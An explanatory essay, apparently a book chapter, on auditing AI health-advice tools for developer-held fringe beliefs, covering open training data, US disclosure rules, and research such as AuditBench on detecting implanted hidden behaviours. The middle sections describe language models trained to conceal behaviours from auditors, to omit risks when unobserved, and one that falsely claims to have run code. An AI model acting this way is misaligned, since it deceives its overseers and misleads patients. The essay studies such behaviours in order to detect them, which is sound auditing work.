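Training examples are easiest to audit by subject. A random sample of 50 of the statin team's 2,000 examples would contain about four on statins, each harmless on its own. A search for "statin" would bring up all 150 statin examples, and someone who read them together would probably notice that none mentions heart attacks.

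### A medical model with open files

Few medical models allow this kind of search. Anyone can download the weights of Google's MedGemma, for example, but not its training data. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) at the Swiss university EPFL describe a family of medical models they built for auditing. They started mostly from base models whose training data is public, fine-tuned them on 533,888 examples, and released the examples, the code, the weights and the exact prompts used to generate the new questions.

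The examples come from four collections. One combines seven public sets of medical questions, and another adds 184,500 new questions in the same style. A third has 24,000 invented patient cases, many with a trap. The fourth has 129,800 questions based on 14,192 clinical guidelines from 16 institutions. An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the new questions and all the answers.

For questions with an answer key, the MeditronFO team had gpt-oss-120b answer each question eight times and dropped the question if no answer matched the key. This filter removes errors only if the key is right. The statin team could use the same filter with its own key to remove every example that defended the drugs. Auditors can look up the key used for MeditronFO.

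An auditor can also see where the team's opinions entered. Four clinicians reviewed the draft prompts, one of which told the model to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments". They narrowed this instruction because ruling out "outdated" treatments could backfire in places with few resources. They also removed wording that assumed an American setting and guideline sources they considered poor. Watson's trainers made similar judgements, but users could not see them. Anyone who disagrees with MeditronFO's clinicians can change the prompts and regenerate the data.

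Open data can still contain errors. One clinician checked 60 items from an early version and rejected ten of them. The team then changed the process to prevent such errors and had two language models check 200 items from each collection. The models flagged between 9.7% and 12.2% of the items, but this is a weak check because they caught only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations.

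The amount of data is a problem too. Reading all 533,888 examples at one a minute would take almost 9,000 hours. If 150 slanted examples were hidden among them, a random sample of 200 would have about a 5% chance of including any. Searching by subject is much faster, but the auditor has to think of the subject first.

Openness also currently comes with somewhat lower accuracy. The largest MeditronFO model averaged 54.56% on five medical tests, up from 48.35% before fine-tuning, while MedGemma scored 63.75%. The MeditronFO team does not intend its models for clinical use.

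### What US rules require developers to disclose

Few companies would release this much voluntarily. In late 2023 the US government finalised a rule, HTI-1, that made some disclosure a condition of federal certification for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to let users look up 31 "source attributes" of the tool. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these attributes to a nutrition label.

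Several of the items that HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists could help an auditor who is looking for a fringe belief:

| Source attribute | How an auditor could use it |
|---|---|
| Bibliographic citation | To check whether the advice rests on a guideline, a disputed study or nothing |
| Developer | To find out what the people responsible have said in public |
| Funding source | To see whether somebody with an interest in the advice paid for it |
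| Release and revision dates | To compare answers from before and after a change |
| Description of training and test data | To look for a one-sided selection |

Older kinds of decision support already had to list their citation, developer, funding source and dates. A doctor would have found it hard to ignore a funding line that named Purdue Pharma beside Practice Fusion's opioid menu. But a funding line would reveal little about a developer who acts from conviction and has no sponsor.

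The 31 attributes are about to be removed by HTI-5, a deregulatory rule from the health department office that runs the certification programme (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The government published the rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it eliminates the AI "model cards", the office's term for these disclosures. The original proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, while the final rule removes 14. The final rule narrows the decision support criterion instead of deleting it, so some of the older items may survive for rule-based tools.

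Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's reasons for the change. The office held that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, rather than the doctors treating patients. This objection seems right to me for auditing, since hospital staff have time to compare a vendor's claims with a tool's behaviour. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts.

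The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticised the proposal for weakening oversight just as hospitals were adopting more AI. But HTI-1 would not have helped with the statin coach either way, because it covers certified record software, not chatbots that people find for themselves.

The FDA's rules also leave gaps. Under a 2016 law, decision software for health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's guidance on this exemption recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose and logic, the data behind it and how they validated it. The agency finalised the guidance in 2022, and a looser version issued in January 2026 seems to be the current one. The guidance is not binding, and the exemption does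 not cover software that advises patients directly.

The FDA has not decided what to do about language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on their "unique risks" and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*), but a discussion paper does not impose duties on developers.

### AuditBench

If the files are missing or incomplete, the auditor has to look for the belief in the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law came up.

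The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 documents, written by a language model, that described fictional tests where the assistant had behaved that way.

Many of the models then admitted their behaviour when asked. To make the test harder, the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained them only on answers that didn't confess, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

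The investigator was a language model agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a target model, used any extra tools the researchers had given it, and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of target model and tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a question | 58.0% |
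| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the target has to continue an answer whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri, a separate auditing program, held with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: adding a pattern associated with honest answers to the target's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. For instance, the agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

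Some tools made the agent perform worse. A model under honesty steering often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. An auditor who pressed the statin coach to confess its biases could have the same problem.

#### Why documents leave clearer traces than demonstrations

Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then given the milder concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on demonstrations and then given the stricter kind. Text completion with the helper model found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, whichever concealment training they had. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

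This is probably because a document-trained model has learned sentences that state the behaviour outright. When it continues raw text, it may produce a similar document that reveals the behaviour. A model trained on demonstrations has learned how to respond in certain conversations, but nothing in its training described the behaviour. Document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after the concealment training.

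This suggests that Mike Adams's Enoch would be easier to audit than the statin coach. Enoch's training material included articles that argue for his views, so an auditor could type the opening of an article about vaccines and see how the model continues it. The coach's 150 examples only demonstrate a way of answering. But sincere developers have no reason to train a model to hide what they believe, so their tool may be easier to audit than the models in even the milder of the two concealment conditions.

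The behaviour most like a fringe belief is the scepticism about AI regulation, since it is an opinion that appears only when its subject comes up. On one document-trained model, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It did so in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable subjects. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about that. With the helper, the agent found the scepticism in 15 runs using prefilling and in 15 using text completion.

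All 56 models had something to find, so these rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had nothing to find. Allowing ten guesses per run is also generous, because an auditor who published ten suspicions about an AI health coach, nine of them false, would be unfair to its developers.

### Amplifying a faint preference

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) look for preferences so faint that they rarely appear in a model's answers. They gave a small Llama model a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta by training it on text about unrelated subjects to match the word probabilities of a copy whose system prompt stated the preference. Someone who read the training text would have found no mention of owls or Fanta.

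The method, which dates from July 2026, relies on the fact that the training slightly changes the model's probabilities on every subject. It has four steps:

1. Take the suspect model and the base model it came from.
2. Attach to the base model a small set of trainable numbers, which act like a short invisible text at the start of every conversation. The researchers call this a cartridge. The base model's own weights stay fixed.
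3. Give both models 5,000 ordinary instructions, and adjust the cartridge until the base model's probabilities match the suspect's as closely as possible.
4. Question the base model with the cartridge attached.

In the third step, the software measures the mismatch with the formula

D = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

where P is the suspect's probability for each possible next word fragment y, and Q is the probability from the base model with its cartridge. Suppose only two continuations are possible, "stop" and "continue". If the suspect gives them 15% and 85% and the copy gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 0.012. If the two models agree, it is zero.

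The cartridge is deliberately too small to copy every difference between the models, so it captures mostly those that push in the same direction on many prompts, such as a general preference for owls. The best size was equivalent to 16 word fragments. Smaller cartridges could not hold the preference, and larger ones also copied the scattered differences that hid it.

The researchers ran two auditing agents 30 times each, before and after this treatment:

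| Hidden preference | Auditing agent | Found in the suspect model | Found after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench's investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench's investigator | 17% | 67% |

The method still worked after further training on mathematics, with Petri finding the owl preference in 28 of 30 runs. It worked less well on Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, where Petri's success rate rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

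An auditor needs the suspect model's output probabilities and a copy of the base model to train on. The implanted preferences suited the method unusually well, because both the implanting and the cartridge work like an addition to the start of the prompt. Talaei and colleagues leave political framing and other complex biases to future work. A belief about statins may be more complex than a preference for Fanta and less complex than a political outlook, and nobody has tested the method on such a belief.

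### Finding the subject on which a model differs

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) describes a method that produces a ranked list of suspicious subjects.

It compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. The auditor picks a public model that is probably clean and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

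Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

where h stands for the activations, and the sum runs over all the prompts x and all the layers of the model. The ordinary prompts almost never touch on the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns to imitate everything else. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for subjects where their activations still differ.

In one test, the suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger the behaviour, but their group scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Prompts from people obsessed with another fictional series scored 2.74. An auditor unaware of the hidden behaviour would have seen both groups near the top of the list.

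The signal was strong for all eight models with a planted trigger. One of them favoured redistributing wealth only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored about 7, and similar prompts that did not set off the behaviour scored 3.69.

Results were weaker for models that companies had released. On politically sensitive questions about China, Qwen2.5 stood out at 5.01, but DeepSeek's model scored 0.85, within the normal range. Results may also be weaker in real audits, since a developer's belief may resemble these cases more than it resembles a planted trigger.

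For the statin coach, the method might put cholesterol drugs near the top of the list even if no one had suspected them. It could do the same for dental anaesthetics if the developers had trained in a belief about those. But it would not reveal what the coach recommends. Training a model to give excellent advice on statins might produce just as large a difference, so the auditor would still have to question the coach about statins.

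The method requires access to the suspect model's activations, which in practice means having its weights or the company's help. The clean model doesn't have to be the exact base model. The method can fail if the belief affects subjects common in ordinary conversation, because the clean model then learns to imitate it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

### Testing how readily a model learns a behaviour

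In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues instead train the model being tested to show the suspected behaviour openly, and measure how readily it does so. If the behaviour is already hidden in the model, a little training should be enough to bring it out.

The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and fine-tunes the suspect on them for about 100 steps, but lets only a random 3% to 25% of the trainable weights change. Another language model then scores how strongly the suspect shows the behaviour. Dividing this score by the score after unrestricted training gives

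R = score with limited training / score with full training

The auditor does the same with a control, either a comparable model without the behaviour or the suspect trained on examples of an unrelated behaviour. A much higher R for the suspect than for the control is evidence that the suspect already had the behaviour. The restriction is essential because any model learns the behaviour when all its weights can change, and the difference in R then disappears.

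One of the test models behaves in a way that is close to giving bad health advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to leave out obvious risks when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and to mention them otherwise. Ten known tricks for drawing out hidden behaviour, with 100 answers for each, did not distinguish this model from a control that always mentioned the risks. After limited training on 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour left out risks clearly more than the control did. The method also distinguished the models in each of the other four pairs they built, and seven of the AuditBench models from the unaltered Qwen3-14B.

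It worked on at least one behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model.

To use the method on the statin coach, an auditor would write several hundred answers that discourage statins, then train the coach and its base model on them. Answers that discourage blood pressure tablets would be a good second control, to rule out a general bias against medication.

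The auditor needs the model's weights, or a fine-tuning service that allows this kind of restriction, and must already suspect a particular behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. Until those error rates are known, a high R is a poor basis for an accusation, though it is a good reason to investigate further.

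### Which advice tools these methods could examine

| Method | What the auditor needs | Must the auditor suspect a subject? | Tested on medical beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a preference with a cartridge | The suspect's output probabilities and a copy of its base model | No | No |
| Matching activations | The suspect's activations and a clean public model | No | No |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | The suspect's weights or a suitable fine-tuning service, examples of the behaviour, and a control | Yes | No, though one test model omitted risks |

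None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is medical either. The most useful next experiment would be to implant a fringe health belief in one model and the orthodox view in another, then check whether any of these methods can identify the model with the fringe belief.

Many advice tools have nothing unusual in their weights. If the statin belief is in the system prompt, a rule or a list of websites, the underlying model is the same one that thousands of other developers use, and examining its weights would reveal nothing about this team. An auditor should therefore find out how the developers built the tool before paying to examine the model.

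Enoch is a better candidate because an auditor can download both it and the original Mistral Nemo without asking Adams. The published Enoch file is compressed, which would complicate the work.

### From a tilt to a belief

Even if the audit finds that the statin coach leaves out the danger of stopping the drug far more often than its base model does, the coach's developers may not share the view behind its answers. Haselhorst and colleagues have the same reservation about their results on Chinese models. Their comparison showed that training had changed how Qwen2.5 processes sensitive questions, but it could not show that anyone had intended the change.

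The auditor can first remove one part of the tool at a time and repeat the same questions to find which part causes the tilt. If the coach omits the danger in 60% of answers with the statin sentence in its prompt and in 9% without it, that sentence causes most of the omissions. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to three lines of its prompt with this kind of test.

The edit log can then show whose account added the sentence. This is good evidence of who typed it, but that person may have been an employee following an order, or may have copied a block of text from another product without reading it closely. Later edits can be better evidence of intent. If a colleague deleted the sentence in April with a note about the evidence from trials, and the founder put it back the next day, carelessness is no longer a plausible explanation.

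When the log is missing or disputed, the timing of a change in the tool's answers can help identify the cause. Suppose an auditor sends the same questions to the coach and its base model every week, and in early March the coach's omission rate jumps from 10% to 60% while the base model's stays at 9%. The developers probably changed something that week. If both rates had jumped together, an update to the base model would be the more likely cause. An outside source can also change, as the CDC's page on vaccines and autism did, so the auditor should check the tool's sources for that week too.

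Timing alone can suggest the wrong cause. America.gov's first refusals came during Trump's launch speech, but outsiders didn't have the edit log, so they could not rule out an innocent cause.

Public statements are the most direct evidence of what somebody believes, and their value depends on how specific they are. An auditor can reason about this with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | belief) / P(evidence | no belief)

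An auditor might start out thinking it equally likely that the founder wrote the sentence from conviction and that he copied it from somewhere, and then find an interview in which he says that almost nobody should take statins. If, to use invented figures, 90% of founders with that conviction would have said so publicly and only 3% of the others would, the odds that he wrote it from conviction rise from even to 30 to 1. If he had said only that statins have side effects, which 90% of founders with the conviction and 60% of the others might say, the odds would rise to just 3 to 2. A second interview with the same message would add little, because it isn't independent of the first.

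A founder's statement matters only if it fits the tilt in the coach's advice. An auditor who started from the founder's opinions and searched the coach's advice until something matched would probably find a false alarm.

Funding is harder to interpret. Practice Fusion's emails linked its opioid menu to a drug company's payment, but FEMM's main donor may have chosen an organisation that already shared his views, so his funding does not show who influenced whom.

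In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment approvals, the companies that run the software receive part of the savings from denials, according to Nonalgorithmic. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share approved rose to 84% after human review, according to records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. The payments give the companies a motive to build a strict tool. But a tool that approved only the clear cases and passed the rest to a clinician could produce the same figures, even if no one was trying to deny care.

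The auditor should also ask the developers. A fraudster would lie, but people who sincerely think statins are harmful have little reason to hide it and may be glad to explain, as Adams was. If the developers did not know about the sentence, or are alarmed by its effect, the auditor has found a mistake that the developers can correct the same day.

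## How can an auditor tell a fringe view from a defensible minority view?

Suppose the auditor has measured the statin coach's bias, traced it to one sentence in the system prompt, and found an interview in which the founder defends that sentence. The founder objects that he holds a minority view, that minorities have been right before, and that the auditor is only enforcing the majority's opinion. To answer him, the auditor needs more than their own opinion of statins.

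An auditor can borrow methods from guideline panels, judges and encyclopedia editors, who have all had to tell fringe views from defensible minority views. These methods lead to the same conclusion about vaccines and autism, but to different conclusions about some other disputes.

### Counting the specialists

A fringe view is a claim that nearly all qualified specialists reject, so the obvious test is to count how many reject it. The auditor writes down the exact claim, decides which specialists are qualified to judge it, and then looks for surveys and statements by their professional bodies. The auditor should choose the specialists before looking at their opinions, because choosing them afterward can produce almost any result.

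Chronic Lyme disease is a good example. Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks, and a few weeks of antibiotics usually cure it. Some patients still have pain, fatigue or trouble concentrating months later. A small group of doctors blames a persisting infection and prescribes antibiotics for months or years. In 2020 the American societies for infectious disease, neurology and rheumatology jointly recommended against this unless there is objective evidence that the infection has persisted or returned. Long treatment has little support among members of those societies but a great deal among members of the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society (ILADS), which favours it.

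Wikipedia's fringe theories guideline sensibly advises editors to compare a view with opinion in the whole field, because a count limited to a few specialists or to the view's supporters is biased.

Even in a well-chosen group, it can be hard to count how many people hold a view. In a survey of 285 primary care doctors in Connecticut, published in 2010, only about 2% said they diagnosed chronic Lyme disease and treated it with long courses of antibiotics. But nearly half were undecided about whether the condition exists, so an auditor who assumed that the other 98% rejected it would greatly overestimate the opposition.

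A large majority may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him are no better evidence than the guru alone. If X and Y are two experts who both believe a claim H, their combined agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

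An expert who just copies another adds no evidence for a claim. Suppose ten experts are each three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. If they formed their opinions independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement multiplies the odds by only three.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the general principle behind Goldman's examples is false. Even if he is right, an auditor can still ask how the specialists came to agree. On vaccines and autism, separate teams in seven countries checked the medical records of millions of children. In the early 1980s, by contrast, most specialists had learned from textbooks that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, and few had looked for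 them there.

### Grading the evidence

An auditor can also go past the specialists' opinions to the studies. Many guideline panels rate these with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty:

| Level | What the panel thinks of the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to it |
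| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to it, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

A panel rates each outcome separately, so the evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks may be high while the evidence that it prevents dementia is low. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, describe the procedure. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating if it finds a problem in any of five areas:

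- Risk of bias, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting.
- Inconsistency between the results of different studies.
- Indirectness, meaning that the studies looked at different patients or treatments from the ones in question.
- Imprecision, which usually means that there were too few patients.
- Publication bias, where studies with disappointing results may never have appeared.

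A panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence when the effect is large, according to *Core GRADE 4* (2025).

An auditor will learn most by comparing the strength of a tool's advice with the certainty of the evidence for it. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) explain that panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. If a tool tells everyone to take a supplement based on very low certainty evidence, its advice is therefore too strong, whatever most specialists think.

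GRADE can mislead an auditor who applies it mechanically. Most of the evidence on vaccines and autism is observational, so it starts with a rating of low certainty, and a panel can't raise the rating for a large effect because the studies found no effect. Someone could then claim that there is only "low certainty" that vaccines don't cause autism. An auditor can avoid this mistake by checking how large an effect the studies leave possible. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children in a study published in 2019. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were 0.93 times as likely to be diagnosed with autism as those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). About 1% of the children were diagnosed, so even the top of that interval would mean only about two extra cases per 10,000.

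The ratings also depend on judgement, so two panels can rate the same trials differently when they disagree only about what matters to patients. Guyatt and Zeng's team give the example of steroids for pneumonia, which prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. A panel that regards five fewer deaths per 1,000 as an important benefit has no reason to lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole interval lies above five, but a panel that sets the threshold at ten does lower it.

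Two panels used GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, but reached different ratings for chronic Lyme disease. The panel from three American societies rated the evidence against further antibiotics as moderate and strongly recommended against them. The International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society (ILADS), in its 2014 guideline, rated the evidence as very low and left the decision to the doctor and patient. The largest trial, by Anneleen Berende and colleagues (2016), gave 280 patients in the Netherlands two weeks of intravenous antibiotics, followed by 12 weeks of either more antibiotics or a placebo. The longer treatment did not improve quality of life more than the shorter one.

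Even if ILADS's rating of very low certainty is correct, it doesn't justify a tool's promise of a cure. The rating would mean that nobody knows whether long treatment works. But the harm is well documented, since some patients have died of infections from the intravenous lines.

### What courts accept as a respectable minority

Judges have had to decide when a doctor may depart from what most colleagues do. In 1979 John Chidester operated on Billy Jones's leg in Pennsylvania, using a tourniquet that he tightened and released at intervals. Afterward, Jones had nerve damage and could not lift his foot properly. At trial, Jones's experts called the technique unacceptable, while Chidester's defended it.

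In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a school of thought protects a doctor in a malpractice case only if a "considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" advocate the treatment. A small minority is not enough, even if its members are eminent. The court declined to put a figure on "considerable", and it left the doctor to prove that the school of thought exists. Courts in several other states, including Arizona, Florida and Washington, are more lenient and have accepted a "respectable minority". But according to an opinion in *Gala v. Hamilton*, a later Pennsylvania case, one person's beliefs don't make a school of thought if nobody else has adopted them.

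English law doesn't require a considerable number of doctors to support a practice. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors in their field accepts as proper, even if another body disagrees. The House of Lords added a safeguard in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). According to a page on the case from isurv, a reference service for surveyors, a judge may still find negligence if nobody can show that the supporting opinion is reasonable or responsible. The opinion must have a logical basis, but the Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground very rarely.

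In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor did not give penicillin to a maternity patient with infected spots, though he knew the bacteria could cause puerperal fever, a dangerous infection after childbirth. Other doctors testified that they would have done the same. The court still found him negligent, because penicillin would have removed a serious risk easily and cheaply.

To apply these tests to the statin coach, the auditor would ask the founder to name cardiologists who believe statins do more harm than good and tell heart attack survivors to stop taking them. A handful of names would fail the Pennsylvania test. They might pass the English one, but only if those cardiologists had a logical answer to the trials in which statins prevented heart attacks.

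The law also helps with omissions, which are hard to interpret in a tool's answers. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023) concerned a man of 39 who died of a cardiac arrest after a hospital discharged him. His cardiologist had not told him about anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. The court ruled in the hospital's favour. In its example, a doctor considers ten possible treatments and rules out six, with the support of a responsible body of opinion. The doctor need not mention those six, but must explain the other four and the important risks of each.

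By this standard, a tool may leave out a treatment that a responsible body of doctors considers unsuitable. The statin coach fails the standard because it recommends stopping a drug without mentioning the main danger of stopping.

These tests are lenient because courts use them to decide whether a doctor has to pay damages, and advice can be mediocre without being negligent. They also apply to what doctors do, so an auditor has to turn a belief into a practice before using them. For example, "vaccines cause autism" becomes "a doctor advises parents to refuse vaccines to avoid autism", and it would be very hard to find a responsible body of paediatricians who support that advice.

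### Wikipedia's rules on sources

Many of the volunteers who edit Wikipedia's medical articles have no medical training, so its guideline on identifying reliable sources (medicine) tells them not to review the research in detail themselves. They should rely on recent systematic reviews, textbooks, and guidelines from major professional and public bodies, and avoid using a single study to contradict these. They can include a significant minority view if they make clear how specialists regard it, and can leave out the views of tiny minorities.

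For borderline cases, the fringe theories guideline separates pseudoscience, such as perpetual motion, from "questionable science", which has a substantial following and is still the subject of reasonable academic debate. It also doesn't class unorthodox proposals from within the scientific community as pseudoscience. These proposals typically try to explain puzzling evidence, whereas advocates of pseudoscience tend to attack mainstream theories while relying on anecdotes or weak statistics.

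This is the quickest test, since an auditor can apply it to dozens of subjects in a day. But it relies heavily on official bodies. Since the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, auditors have had to compare these bodies with each other instead of trusting any one.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to five claims. No court or panel has ruled on most of these combinations, so several entries are estimates.

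| Claim | Specialists | Graded evidence | Courts | Wikipedia's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | Nearly all reject it | Large studies found no link | Very hard to defend | Fringe |
| Long-term antibiotics help in chronic Lyme disease | Most of the relevant societies reject it; a small one supports it | Trials found no lasting benefit | Doubtful in Pennsylvania, arguable in England | Mention, with its low acceptance |
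| Graded exercise helps in ME/CFS (after 2021) | Divided | Panels disagree | Probably defensible | Report both sides |
| Bacteria cause stomach ulcers (1985) | Most reject it | Very low certainty | Doubtful in Pennsylvania | Unorthodox science, mentioned briefly |
| Kidney formulas should adjust for race (2019) | Most accept it | Supported by data on accuracy | Standard practice | Mainstream |

#### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

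ME/CFS, or chronic fatigue syndrome, is a disabling illness of unknown cause in which exertion often makes patients worse. Graded exercise therapy raises a patient's activity in fixed steps. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England, recommended it in 2007 for people with mild or moderate illness. NICE reversed this recommendation in its 2021 guideline, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*. Under the new guideline, doctors should no longer offer any programme with fixed increases in activity, as the patients' charity Action for M.E. records in *Hot topics*.

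NICE's reviewers rated the evidence as low or very low quality. Patients in these trials knew which treatment they were getting and judged their own improvement, and many trials had not required participants to have symptoms that worsened after exertion. The panel also heard from patients who said that the therapy had harmed them. The reversal was not caused by new trials with bad results, and the largest trial, PACE, which had 641 patients, had reported a benefit in 2011.

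Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, had used the same grading system in 2019 and found moderate certainty that exercise therapy reduces fatigue by the end of treatment. In *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, critics of the new guideline accuse NICE of mishandling the evidence. Qualified specialists and official bodies openly disagree, so this is a contested view. An advice tool that recommends graded exercise may conflict with English guidance, but that alone is not evidence that its developer holds a fringe belief.

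In this case, a count of specialists would also have missed many of the strongest objections, which for years came from patients.

#### The race coefficient

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A widely used American formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If the formula gave 18 for a white patient, it would give 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test, which suggests healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the white patient would qualify.

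In September 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. An advice tool that applied the race coefficient would have passed every test in the table in 2019 but, with no change to its code, would have failed most of them a few years later.

Better measurements alone don't explain this. In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues compared the formulas with directly measured kidney function. In Black participants, the old formula typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units, while the new one underestimated it by 3.6. In everyone else, both formulas overestimated it, the old one by 0.5 units and the new one by 3.9. The task force also considered that race is a poor stand-in for biology, and that an overestimate can delay a Black patient's care. Accuracy tests can't settle which errors are worse, and a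 developer who dropped the race coefficient in 2018 would have been taking a defensible position on that question.

### What a layperson can check

Auditors are often laypeople on some of the subjects they audit. Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and identifies five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their track records.

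A layperson can't verify most of the technical claims in experts' arguments, so the arguments are difficult to judge directly. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers back, that is some sign that the first expert knows more, although a skilled debater can create the same impression.

Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. But often both sides have interests. Some doctors earn their living from treating chronic Lyme disease, while Connecticut's attorney general investigated the infectious disease society over conflicts of interest among its panel members. An independent review later upheld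 the panel's recommendations.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check later. In 2001 few people could calculate when an eclipse would occur in 2130, but on the day anyone in the right place will be able to see whether the prediction was correct.

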